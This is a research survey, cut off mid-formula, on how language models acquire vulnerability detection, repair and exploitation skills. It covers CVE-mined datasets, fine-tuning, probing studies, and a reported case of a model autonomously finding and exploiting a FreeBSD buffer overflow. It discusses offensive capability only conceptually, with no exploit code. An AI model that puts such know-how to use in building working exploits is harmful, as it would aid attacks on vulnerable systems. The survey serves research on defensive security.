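# How cybersecurity skill transfers from code pretraining and small vulnerability datasets

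## What are code pretraining, vulnerability datasets and transfer?

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and most current ones learn from source code as well as prose. Some can find security flaws in software, repair them and write attacks that exploit them. Two kinds of training can give a model these skills. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses enormous collections of ordinary code that nobody has sorted into secure and insecure. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set chosen by a developer, which in security research often consists of functions labelled vulnerable or safe. A developer who wants to strengthen defenders without helping attackers needs to know how much each stage contributes to each skill.

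### One flaw, from mistake to exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. In March 2026 the developers of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, fixed one in the code that checks signed requests to a file server. According to the note that accompanies the fix, FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), a routine copied part of an incoming message into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, without checking that it would fit. The message could supply up to 400 bytes, but the buffer was much smaller. Bytes that do not fit overwrite neighbouring memory, some of which can determine which instruction the computer runs next. Memory-safety flaws like this one are common in C and C++, languages that leave the checking to the programmer.

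Two public catalogues cover the flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts mistakes by type, and this one is a stack-based buffer overflow, listed in MITRE's *CWE-121*. The stack is the memory where a running function keeps its temporary data. CWE entries form a hierarchy, so an answer that gives the wrong type can still be in the right family. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE identifier as referring to one specific vulnerability. This flaw is CVE-2026-4747, and many other CVEs share its CWE type.

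Even for a flaw this simple, the public descriptions conflict. According to the repair note, an unauthenticated user can take over the machine. The official record, the CVE Program's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), and the advisory that FreeBSD (2026) sent to its users both limit takeover of the kernel, the core of the operating system, to an authenticated user. The severity score in the CVE record, 8.8 out of 10, is also based on an attacker who already has some access. When researchers turn such records into training data, these conflicts end up in the data along with the code.

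The fix, or patch, adds a length check before the copy. Because FreeBSD is open source, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the routine, and most vulnerability datasets are built from pairs like this.

A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger a vulnerability. For a memory-safety flaw, it is often just an input that crashes the program. Claims about these flaws are easy to check because tools such as AddressSanitizer monitor a program's memory accesses and stop the program when it accesses memory it should not. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found with an Anthropic model, and every one proved to be real.

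An exploit uses a vulnerability to do something the software should forbid. The exploit for the FreeBSD flaw gave complete control of the server. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request. They also report that the attack needed no login. If so, the CVE record understates the danger. Some crashes are much harder to turn into exploits than others. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw that crashes FFmpeg, a video-processing library, but the Anthropic researchers believed it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In their own tests, they grade crashes on five levels, from a basic crash to full control over what the program executes.

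### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and code. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the average surprise over a text of T tokens:

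loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the training loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The formula has no term for security, but in well-written C a length check often comes before a copy, and a model that predicts such code well has to learn that pattern in some form. It also has to predict the careless code that is plentiful in the same collections.

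Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, called the backbone. For vulnerability detection, the typical training example is a single function with a label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 227 studies and found that fine-tuning on such data is the most common way to train a model for this task. Some researchers replace the model's output layer with a classifier that predicts the label. Others keep the text format and train on instructions paired with correct answers. Many update every weight, while others use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

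Developers of the largest models can also add cyber-specific training, which is training after pretraining that deliberately uses security tasks. For example, a developer might reward a model for solving capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the solver must obtain a hidden string from an intentionally weak system. The training therefore need not resemble a set of labelled functions.

### How researchers build vulnerability datasets

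Researchers build most datasets of real vulnerabilities the same way, which *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) describes before proposing improvements. They gather CVE records, keep those that link to a fixing commit (a recorded change to a project's code), and extract the functions that the commit changed. They label the version of each function before the change "vulnerable" and the version after it "safe". If the dataset also marks locations, they label the lines that the fix deleted or modified as vulnerable.

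To build their dataset, VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont first downloaded 404,454 CVE records, but only 30,773, about one in thirteen, had a patch link pointing to a commit. The finished dataset has 503,332 functions, 28,334 of them vulnerable, in 21 languages. Its makeup also reflects who files CVEs. The Linux kernel project began assigning its own in 2024, at a rate of thousands a year, and kernel code now makes up 75.1 percent of VulSpot's vulnerable C and C++ functions. Linux can easily dominate any dataset mined from CVEs today.

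The recipe does not handle fixes like the FreeBSD patch, which only adds a check. Such a fix deletes nothing, so a dataset that locates vulnerabilities by deleted or modified lines has no location to record. Ouchebara and Dupont report that 32.6 percent of their vulnerable C and C++ functions have fixes that only add code. Checks are also central to security fixes in general. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) lists the most frequent fix actions from a manual study of patches, and adding, changing or removing a precondition check accounts for more than half of the actions listed.

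When no CVE record links to a fix, someone has to find it among the project's other changes. *Favia* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel's history has over 1.4 million commits, few of them security fixes, and that a fix can closely resemble an ordinary edit. For Devign, an early and still popular dataset, security researchers labelled by hand the commits found by a keyword search. Other datasets take their labels from static analysers, which inspect code without running it, or use artificial programs with known mistakes planted in them. Planted mistakes give reliable labels but rather unrealistic code. Labels mined from real commits are less reliable, because one commit often mixes a security fix with unrelated edits, and harmless functions then get labelled as vulnerable.

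Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, fine-tuned three backbones on each of five widely used datasets. Their counts give a fair idea of the scale (the percentages follow from the counts):

| Dataset | Functions | Vulnerable | Share vulnerable | CWE types | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 27,300 | 12,400 | 45% | no labels | 13 million |
| LineVul | 189,000 | 10,900 | 6% | 91 | 191 million |
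| VDISC | 1.29 million | 83,000 | 6% | 5 | 161 million |
| PrimeVul | 235,000 | 7,000 | 3% | 140 | 225 million |
| MegaVul | 339,000 | 17,400 | 5% | 169 | 123 million |

Published dataset sizes vary with the release and filtering. Kaniewski and colleagues count 48,687 functions in Devign. These datasets are small next to pretraining collections, which now often contain trillions of tokens. The number of examples per vulnerability type matters most, and it is smaller still. PrimeVul has about 7,000 vulnerable functions across 140 CWE types, an average of 50 each. In datasets of this sort, a few common types account for most of the examples, while many others have one or two.

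PrimeVul is also strictly filtered. It merges four earlier datasets, removes duplicates, and includes a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the fix changed or if the CVE description pointed to it. This rule makes the labels more accurate but discards some genuine vulnerabilities.

Most mined datasets also lack a working program in which to trigger the flaw. *GraftyVul* (2026) calls them "label-only" because they supply only code and a label saying whether it is vulnerable. ARVO, which is built from bugs that Google's automated testing service finds in open-source projects, is one of the exceptions. A model can learn to classify functions from labels alone, but testing whether it can crash or exploit a program requires a program that runs.

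### The tasks, and which side they serve

"Finding vulnerabilities" covers several different jobs, and a score on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Task | What the model must produce | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A verdict on whether code is vulnerable | Defensive |
| Classification | The type of weakness, usually a CWE entry | Defensive |
| Localisation | The lines or statements at fault | Defensive |
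| Reproduction | An input that triggers a known flaw | Either |
| Repair | A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | Defensive |
| Secure code writing | New code that does its job without vulnerabilities | Defensive |
| Exploitation | Code or input that gains a forbidden effect | Offensive |

Research has concentrated on the top of this table. Of the studies that Kaniewski and colleagues surveyed, 156 classify code as vulnerable or not, and 90 classify the type of weakness (some do both). A minority also address localisation or repair.

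The last column reflects convention more than any property of the skill. A defender and an attacker examining the FreeBSD routine both need to notice that the copy can exceed the buffer, and their work differs only after that. Repair can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was and machines without the patch remain vulnerable. Exploitation has defensive uses too. Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the source alone they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable, because they would have expected a standard compiler protection to stop it. The attempt to exploit it revealed that the protection was missing there, which showed how urgent the repair was.

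Still, the labels reflect a real difference in what the tasks require. To reproduce or exploit a vulnerability, a model must work out how a running program behaves under a hostile input, often over many attempts. Saying in one word whether a function is vulnerable requires much less, and a model can sometimes answer correctly for the wrong reasons.

### Measuring transfer

Transfer is a change in performance on one task that results from training on another task or dataset. If A is the training and B is the test, then

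transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training on A

The difference can be negative, for example when a model trained on yes-or-no verdicts gets worse at naming weakness types. Attributing the difference to the security content of A is harder than calculating it.

The score on B has to measure skill, but a program that calls every function safe would be right on 97 percent of PrimeVul. A paired test prevents this by showing the model both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code, so that a constant answer is right exactly half the time. The experimenter must also give the untuned backbone the same test, with the same prompt and marking rules, and look at how it fails. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's experiment, fine-tuning raised the small model Qwen3-4B's score by at least 27 points, mainly because the model had previously declined to answer most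 questions.

That case suggests adding a control to a simple before-and-after design by training a second copy of the backbone for just as long on similar material without the security content, such as the same functions with shuffled labels. The second copy's gain comes from practice with the format, so only the first copy's additional gain can be attributed to A.

Test code must also be new to the model. When Ouchebara and Dupont split their C and C++ functions at random, 57 percent of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, usually the repaired version of the same function. Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split prevents this overlap with the fine-tuning data. Copies in the pretraining data are harder to rule out, so researchers commonly test on vulnerabilities disclosed after the backbone's training ended. Zibaeirad and Vieira set aside 206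 samples from 2025 for this. They also compared weakness types covered by the fine-tuning labels with types that were not covered, because a model that had learned about particular weaknesses should improve most on those.

Whatever the test, measuring transfer from code pretraining requires comparing the finished model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on code. Developers seldom build such a model at full scale, so researchers usually have to compare models that also differ in size, data and later training. The evidence for what code pretraining contributes is therefore less controlled than the evidence for fine-tuning.

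### Learning and elicitation

A real gain on B can still have two explanations. Training on A may have taught the model something new, or it may have brought out a skill the model already had but did not display, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that unchecked memory copies are dangerous, but answers a question about a function with a vague summary of what the function does. A few hundred labelled examples could raise its score sharply by showing it what kind of answer is expected, without teaching it anything new about memory.

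One way to distinguish elicitation from new learning is to give the untuned model a better prompt, a few solved examples, or tools and several attempts. If it then matches the fine-tuned model, elicitation explains the gain. If none of these methods closes the gap, new learning becomes more likely, though failure to elicit a skill does not prove that the skill is absent. Zibaeirad and Vieira gave their models a plain question with no solved examples and left richer prompting to future work, so their baselines may understate what the untuned models could do.

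The boundary between eliciting a skill and teaching it is not sharp. Fine-tuning may strengthen a weak association until it becomes useful, which could be described either way. The distinction still affects how much it matters who controls a small dataset. If the dataset only elicits a skill the backbone already had, withholding it removes one route to that skill but leaves others open. Control matters more if the dataset teaches the skill.

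## What do models learn about vulnerabilities from ordinary code?

Anything a model learns about vulnerabilities in pretraining is a by-product of predicting tokens. Several features of the data could contribute. Researchers have tested a few of them, mostly in small models, and the effects of the rest are conjecture.

### How prediction could teach security

A model that has learned conventions such as checking a length before a copy should give a low probability to code that breaks them, which could act as a warning. The warning would be rough, because most unusual code is harmless and some mistakes are common enough to look normal.

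A model can also better predict which variable comes next if it tracks where each variable got its value and what has happened to it since, which programmers call data flow. Many memory-safety flaws are visible only to a reader who follows the data flow. In the FreeBSD routine, for example, the copy looks ordinary until the reader compares the length given in the message with the size of the buffer.

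Public repositories also contain histories of changes, including bug fixes, and the web contains security advisories, bug reports and detailed write-ups of old exploits. If the pretraining data includes these commits, it contains the same function with and without a mistake. The advisories, reports and write-ups could teach the model what a use-after-free is and how people have exploited one, without the model having to infer either from code. We can only guess how much this prose contributes unless someone removes it from a large model's pretraining data and measures what the model loses.

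### Learning from ordinary bug fixes

The clearest experiments concern repair, because small repair models take little enough compute to train from scratch several times on different data. In *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code*, Chen, Kommrusch and Monperrus (2021) ran such experiments with VRepair, a model that patches vulnerable C functions. They first trained it on 534,858 function changes from GitHub commits whose messages mentioned fixing a bug, then on 2,226 vulnerability fixes from Big-Vul, a dataset built from CVE records. Given a function with the first faulty line marked and the CWE type, the model had to produce the patch. They repeated the experiment on a second dataset, CVEfixes.

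The score is the share of test functions for which at least one of 50 attempts matched the real patch exactly:

| Training | Big-Vul | CVEfixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixes only | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| Restoring damaged code, then vulnerability fixes | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| General bug fixes only | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| General bug fixes, then vulnerability fixes | 21.9% | 22.7% |

A model that had never trained on the vulnerability dataset did better than one trained only on that dataset. In the second row, which is the closest to ordinary pretraining, the model learned to restore tokens that software had deleted or masked in functions from the same GitHub collection. Since the code in both rows came from that collection, the gap between the second row and the last suggests that examples of people fixing mistakes taught the model something that the code alone did not.

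The advantage grew when the test vulnerabilities were newer than those in the training data. On Big-Vul, the model trained only on vulnerability fixes fell to 1.5 percent, while the model trained in both stages reached 19.2 percent.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the test setup. The best Big-Vul result drops from 21.9 to 9.0 percent with one attempt instead of 50, and from 21.9 to 11.0 percent without the marked line. Exact matching, however, lowers scores by rejecting correct patches that differ from the developer's. The "general" bug fixes probably included some security fixes, and a few may have been the test answers, because the keywords used to select them included "vulnerability" and the commits date from 2017 and 2018, which Big-Vul also covers.

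Mastropaolo, Nardone and colleagues (2024) studied the same question with a pretrained model in *How the Training Procedure Impacts the Performance of Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Patching*. They first re-examined the data of VulRepair, an earlier system whose developers had reported that it produced exact patches for 30 percent of test functions on the first attempt. About 40 percent of the test examples also appeared in the training set. When Mastropaolo and colleagues removed the duplicates and retrained the model, the score fell to 3.3 percent.

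They trained 23 models on the clean data, varying only the training procedure. A model with no pretraining patched 2.4 percent of the functions at the first attempt. CodeT5, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on 8.3 million functions by filling in hidden tokens, patched 3.3 percent. This training is called self-supervised because the text itself supplies the answers. When they also trained CodeT5 on the VRepair bug fixes, before the vulnerability fixes, the score rose to 12.3 percent. They concluded that pretraining always helps and that supervised training on bug fixes helps much more than self-supervised training. However, CodeT5 had already had self-supervised training, so the result measures only what the bug fixes added to it. VRepair provides a more direct comparison, with the same ranking.

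The remaining 20 models were fine-tuned with varied prompt formats. The best format doubled the self-supervised model's score to 6.8 percent, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left some of what the model learned in pretraining unused.

Mastropaolo and colleagues attribute the benefit of bug fixes to what they have in common with vulnerability fixes. Their example is a pair of functions from the Linux terminal code that need the same two fields reset, with one fix in the vulnerability test set and the other in the bug-fix collection. But the functions have the same name and almost the same body, and differ mainly in the lock they use. They look like two versions of one kernel function, in which case the bug-fix collection already contained the answer to this test. One example cannot show how common this is, but it does mean that some of the jump from 3.3 to 12.3 percent could come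 from memorizing particular fixes.

### Does more code make a better detector?

Repairing vulnerabilities requires writing code fluently, so practice at fixing code unsurprisingly helps. Code pretraining improves detection less. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned several families of small models, some pretrained on prose and some on code, on the same merged collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities. It reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

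Training on code by token prediction alone did not significantly improve vulnerability detection. PolyCoder, which trained from scratch on GitHub code that included over 24,000 C and C++ repositories, scored slightly below GPT-2, which trained on web pages. CodeT5 and its descendant NatGen did best. CodeT5 also learns to identify and restore the names of variables and functions, and NatGen learns to turn deliberately awkward code back into what a developer would write. Chen, Ding and colleagues concluded that training tasks designed for code matter more than model size, because a CodeT5 with 60 million parameters nearly matched the larger versions.

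Their numbers support a weaker claim. T5 Base, CodeT5's counterpart trained on English web text, already scored 42.3, well ahead of the code models in the other families. CodeT5 scored 3.4 points higher, but its code training introduced both new tasks and new data, including C, so the gain could come from either or both. The researchers also checked by hand 50 of the functions labelled vulnerable in their new dataset and found that only 60 percent of the labels were right, so a three-point difference deserves some caution.

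*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for code-specific pretraining tasks. It tested 18 models on 25,536 functions from commits newer than the open models' pretraining data. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing gives 50 percent. PDBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, did best, scoring 71.3 percent after fine-tuning. Its pretraining includes predicting which statements control whether others run and which values depend on which, so it is trained directly on data flow. CodeBERT, which is the same size but was not explicitly trained on code structure, scored 67.0 percent. Two models trained on one aspect of structure scored in between.

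That order would be expected if tracking dependencies helps to find vulnerabilities. It could also have other explanations, because the models were pretrained on different code, and CodeBERT's data contained no C or C++. The comparison with large models is less reliable because Li and colleagues updated every weight in the small models but used LoRA for the large ones. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 34 billion parameters scored between 65 and 70 percent, and PDBERT's lead over the best large model, DeepSeek-Coder, was 0.8 points. With 646 vulnerable functions in the test, sampling error alone is about one point.

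Comparisons of newer general models with their code-specialised relatives also give small differences. Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, fine-tuned five such pairs for detection. The code model won three times, by 3 to 7 points of F1, and lost twice, by 6 and 21 points. Both losses came from badly matched pairs. In one, for instance, a DeepSeek code model from 2023 faced a reasoning model from 2025. In the two pairs closest in size and age, Gemma and Qwen, the code model came out slightly ahead:

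| General model | Code model | General, F1 | Code, F1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | CodeBERT | 35.0 | 37.9 | Chen, Ding and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Base | PolyCoder | 33.0 | 32.0 | Chen, Ding and colleagues |
| T5 Base | CodeT5 Base | 42.3 | 45.7 | Chen, Ding and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B | CodeGemma-7B | 73 | 76 | Sultana and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67 | 74 | Sultana and colleagues |

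The two studies' scores are not comparable because Sultana and colleagues used a balanced dataset. They also left commit messages in the fine-tuning data, and these messages can reveal whether the code is vulnerable. Without fine-tuning, their Qwen result reverses, and the general model scores 58 against the code model's 32. Calling every function vulnerable would have scored about 67, so those two numbers mostly reflect how often each model answers "vulnerable". *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) tested a larger Qwen pair, with 32 billion parameters each, inside a detector that looks up descriptions of known vulnerabilities. Replacing the code model with the general one lowered the score on a paired test by one percentage point.

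Current general models also train on a great deal of code, so these experiments compare models trained on a lot of code with models trained on even more. They therefore don't show that code contributes little. The only models with no code in pretraining are among the small, old systems that Chen, Ding and colleagues tested.

The effect of scale is even harder to separate from other factors. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early model trained on public code, reported that Codex was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary static analysers. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw on its own. Model size, data and later training all changed in between, so we can't tell how much of the progress came from ordinary code.

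### Information that the answers leave out

When Li and colleagues asked models whether functions were vulnerable, without fine-tuning them first, some gave useless answers. CodeLlama-13B, for example, called practically every function vulnerable. Such a model's internal states might still distinguish vulnerable code from safe code, and researchers look for this with probes. *LPASS* (2025) describes a linear probe as a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's hidden states (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next). The model's own weights stay fixed.

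In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) probed eight open models on C functions from before and after security fixes. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, with 0.5 being chance level. The probes easily told two weakness types apart, with an average AUROC of about 0.91, but were much worse at detecting whether a single function was vulnerable, at about 0.65.

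The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe can separate code vulnerable to SQL injection from code with a buffer overflow by whether it queries a database or handles memory, without detecting a flaw in either. The probes did much worse on pairs of similar memory errors.

Melo and colleagues found a stronger signal when they compared each function with its own repaired version. They averaged the hidden states of the vulnerable functions (v̄) and of the secure ones (s̄) and took the direction from one average to the other:

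d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

A pair counts as correctly ranked if (vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0, that is, if the vulnerable version lies further along the direction d than its fix. This held for 87 to 88 percent of the pairs not used to compute d. The two results are compatible because unrelated functions differ from each other far more than a function differs from its patched version, which hides the small, consistent shift within pairs when functions are examined in isolation.

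Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the shift may track the edits that security patches tend to share, such as adding a check, rather than danger. To rule this out, they would need pairs from harmless changes such as refactoring, and they report that such data hardly exist for C. Their probes agree with the backbone comparisons on one point, in that Qwen2.5-7B and its code-specialised version gave nearly identical results on single functions (0.654 and 0.657).

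Wiryadi (2026) ran a harder test in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. Wiryadi trained probes for five open models on Python functions with four weakness types, then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, from projects not in the training data. The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61 to 67 percent of cases. This is well below Melo and colleagues' figure, although the two studies also differ in programming language and in how they separated training and test projects. In preliminary runs on weakness types that occur mainly in C and C++, Wiryadi's probes did no better than chance.

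The same models' written answers were far less informative. They gave the same verdict on both versions in 72 to 97 percent of cases, and were right about both in at most 13 percent. Some of the missing information remained in the probabilities behind the answers. Wiryadi let the models reason first, then compared how strongly each one favoured "yes" over "no" on the two versions. The probe's advantage over this method was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

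These gaps between probe results and model answers illustrate why a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information. A probe is a separate classifier trained on labelled vulnerabilities, so it can pick up any pattern in the hidden states that correlates with the labels, whether or not later layers respond to it. A powerful enough probe can even learn arbitrary labels, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019, which is why most of these researchers prefer simple ones. Hidden states also retain much of the input text, so a probe's success may reveal more about the code than about the model. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes detect vulnerable code better when the prompt contains a few worked examples, so at least part of the signal depends on what the model has been asked to do.

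To show that a model uses the information in its hidden states, researchers have to change those states and see whether the answer changes. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, tried this on Gemma-2-2b, a small general model, without fine-tuning it. When they replaced one layer's output with its average over the dataset, the detection rate fell from 100 to 6 percent. Switching off 20 neurons in another layer halved the detection rate. They also found that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, responded mainly to safe patterns. In their account, the model calls code vulnerable when these heads do not respond. This would fit the idea that pretraining teaches a model what normal code looks like, and that the model recognizes flaws as departures from it.

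This evidence is suggestive at best. An untuned model of this size is very unlikely to detect every vulnerability in PrimeVul, so the starting rate of 100 percent probably reflects selected examples or a tendency to answer "vulnerable". Removing a whole layer can also disrupt much more than the model's ability to judge security. The result for the 20 neurons is more interesting, but it means little without a comparison to removing 20 random neurons from the same layer and a check that the model can still answer other questions about the same code.

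## What does a small vulnerability dataset add?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled functions often raises a model's detection score, sometimes by a very large amount. The gain may come from new knowledge, but it may also come from learning the answer format, from answering "vulnerable" more or less often, or from starting to use knowledge that the model already had from pretraining.

### One training step

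Suppose the training example is the FreeBSD routine with the label "vulnerable", coded as y = 1. The model reads the function and outputs a probability p that it is vulnerable. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each trainable weight w changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

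new w = w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step raises p to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20. In practice, the program averages over a batch of functions before each update. Zibaeirad and Vieira used batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.0002 and a single pass through the data. The loss doesn't depend on why a function got its label, so any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether it is a missing length check or the coding style of a project that files many CVEs.

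With LoRA, the update applies only to the added matrices, which come in thin pairs, A and B, one pair beside each original matrix W. For an input x, the layer then computes

Wx + (α/r) × B(Ax)

where r is the rank, the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers each, so 131,072 trained numbers stand beside the 16.8 million frozen ones, or about 0.8 percent.

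That is still large relative to the dataset. Zibaeirad and Vieira attached such matrices to all the attention and feed-forward layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, this adds up to about 42 million trained numbers, or roughly 6,000 for every vulnerable function in PrimeVul. LoRA therefore has more than enough capacity to memorise a training set. It mainly limits the kind of change training can make, since a rank-16 update can alter a matrix's output along only 16 directions.

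### A classifier or a written answer

The probability p in this loss comes from a classification head, a small classifier that replaces the model's output layer. A developer can instead train the model to write "Vulnerable" or "Safe", using the pretraining loss averaged over only the answer's tokens. The model isn't trained to predict the code itself, so a 700-token function with a one-word answer supplies only one or two training targets.

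Ouchebara and Dupont (2025), in *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection*, compared the two formats on Llama 3.1 8B, along with several ways of putting examples in the prompt. They used Big-Vul and PrimeVul, discarding safe functions until the classes were equal in size, and a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

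| Model and method | Big-Vul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, question only | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Llama, six random examples in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Llama, six similar examples in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama, briefly tuned on six similar examples | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama, tuned on the training set, written answer | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Llama, tuned on the training set, classification head | 0.95 | 0.74 |
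| The same, then briefly tuned on six similar examples | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT, tuned on the training set | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| UniXcoder, tuned on the training set | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The classification head scored 17 points higher than the written answer on PrimeVul. Part of that gap could come from the backbone, because the head was added to the base model and the written answers came from the instruction-tuned version. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same backbone for both formats and found little difference between them. On C code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 73.9 with a head, and between 71.3 and 74.0 when it wrote an explanation before its verdict.

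### What a score of 0.97 measures

The gap between 0.97 on Big-Vul and 0.77 on PrimeVul has a lot to do with the labels. Weyssow and colleagues collected earlier estimates that 25 percent of the functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul really are vulnerable, compared with 92 percent in PrimeVul. A detector that flagged only real vulnerabilities would disagree with most of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels and score badly. A model that scores 0.97 on Big-Vul has therefore learned to predict the labels, which is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities. Duplicates may also have raised the Big-Vul scores, since only PrimeVul filters them out.

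Llama's larger size improved its scores very little on either dataset. UniXcoder, a code model with 125 million parameters, matched the best Llama result on PrimeVul. All of these scores come from a single split of the data, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Balanced test sets also make the detectors look more useful than they are. On PrimeVul, the best Llama version caught 85 percent of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 32 percent of the safe ones. In a codebase where 3 percent of functions are vulnerable, only about one in 13 flagged functions would actually be vulnerable. Weyssow and colleagues measured this effect in Java, where their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 85 on balanced data but 39 with ten safe functions for every vulnerable one.

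### Examples in the prompt

Without examples, Llama labeled almost every function in PrimeVul vulnerable and was right 51 percent of the time. Six random examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 64 percent. Tuning with a classification head on the whole training set brought it to 74 percent. The six examples gave more than half the gain that tuning did, although they are unlikely to have taught the model much about vulnerabilities in general. Examples with the same weakness type as the test function did no better than random ones.

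Ouchebara and Dupont draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that examples in a prompt can only help a model retrieve what it already knows, and that fine-tuning works better because it adds new knowledge. New knowledge may explain the remaining ten points. However, a classification head also removes the need to put a verdict into words, and the version tuned on the same data to give written answers did worse on PrimeVul than the untuned model with six random examples.

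Similar examples helped more than random ones, but they are a less clean test of what the model already knew, because much of what they supply is the answer to a similar question. Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, functions that were all vulnerable and asked which of four weakness types each one had. Twenty retrieved examples raised F1 from 36 to 74, above the 59 that Gemini reached after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. Copying the labels of the most similar training function, without asking a language model for a verdict, gave exactly the right set of types 41.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for Gemini with ten random examples and 48.6 percent with ten retrieved ones.

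Fine-tuning still performed much better when Trad and Chehab applied it to CodeBERT, which scored 91. Google's platform limited Gemini's training set to 2,000 examples, but the models Trad and Chehab trained on their own hardware had no such limit, so comparing Gemini with CodeBERT gives only weak evidence of which backbone learns better.

### When the prompt contains the answer

*Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) isolates the effect of format almost completely. The goal was for small models to write explanations that software can check. Each prompt gave the verdict, the CWE type and the evidence, usually the lines at fault or the lines that a fix had changed, so the model only had to write these up in a fixed format. The researchers first trained it on 300 artificial templates with no security content, then on 1,248 real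 records.

Tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's verdict accuracy from 4.8 to 96.6 percent, but the untuned score was low partly because it excluded correct verdicts that weren't in the required wording. When the researchers accepted any wording, 150 of the untuned model's 355 answers contained a verdict, and 148 of those were right. All the errors made by the three tuned models were answers with no verdict. Given five attempts, the untuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B produced a correct verdict for 83 percent of the records, more than the 79 percent it reached in one attempt after tuning.

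Akhond and colleagues state that they did not measure detection. They could not have measured it with their data, because 306 of the safe records contain the same code as a vulnerable record, with only the evidence removed. Besides improving the format, tuning raised the share of lines identified by the static analyser that Qwen cited from 60 percent to 87.5 percent. The share of variable and function names in its explanations that occurred in the code stayed at 94.6 percent.

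### Learning from a larger model's explanations

A label contains very little information, so many recent projects train small models on explanations written by a larger one. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, give the general form of the loss:

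loss = α × (error against the true label) + (1 − α) × (divergence from the teacher's output)

The weight α sets how much the student learns from the dataset rather than from the teacher. Wei and colleagues report that small models tuned on teacher-generated material outperform both their own base models and larger general models.

Weyssow and colleagues add bad explanations to the good ones. They built a collection of over 18,000 samples in five programming languages, and for each function their teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote one explanation supporting the true label and another defending the opposite label. The student's loss has two parts:

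loss = loss on the correct explanation − λ × log σ(log[odds(correct) / odds(flawed)])

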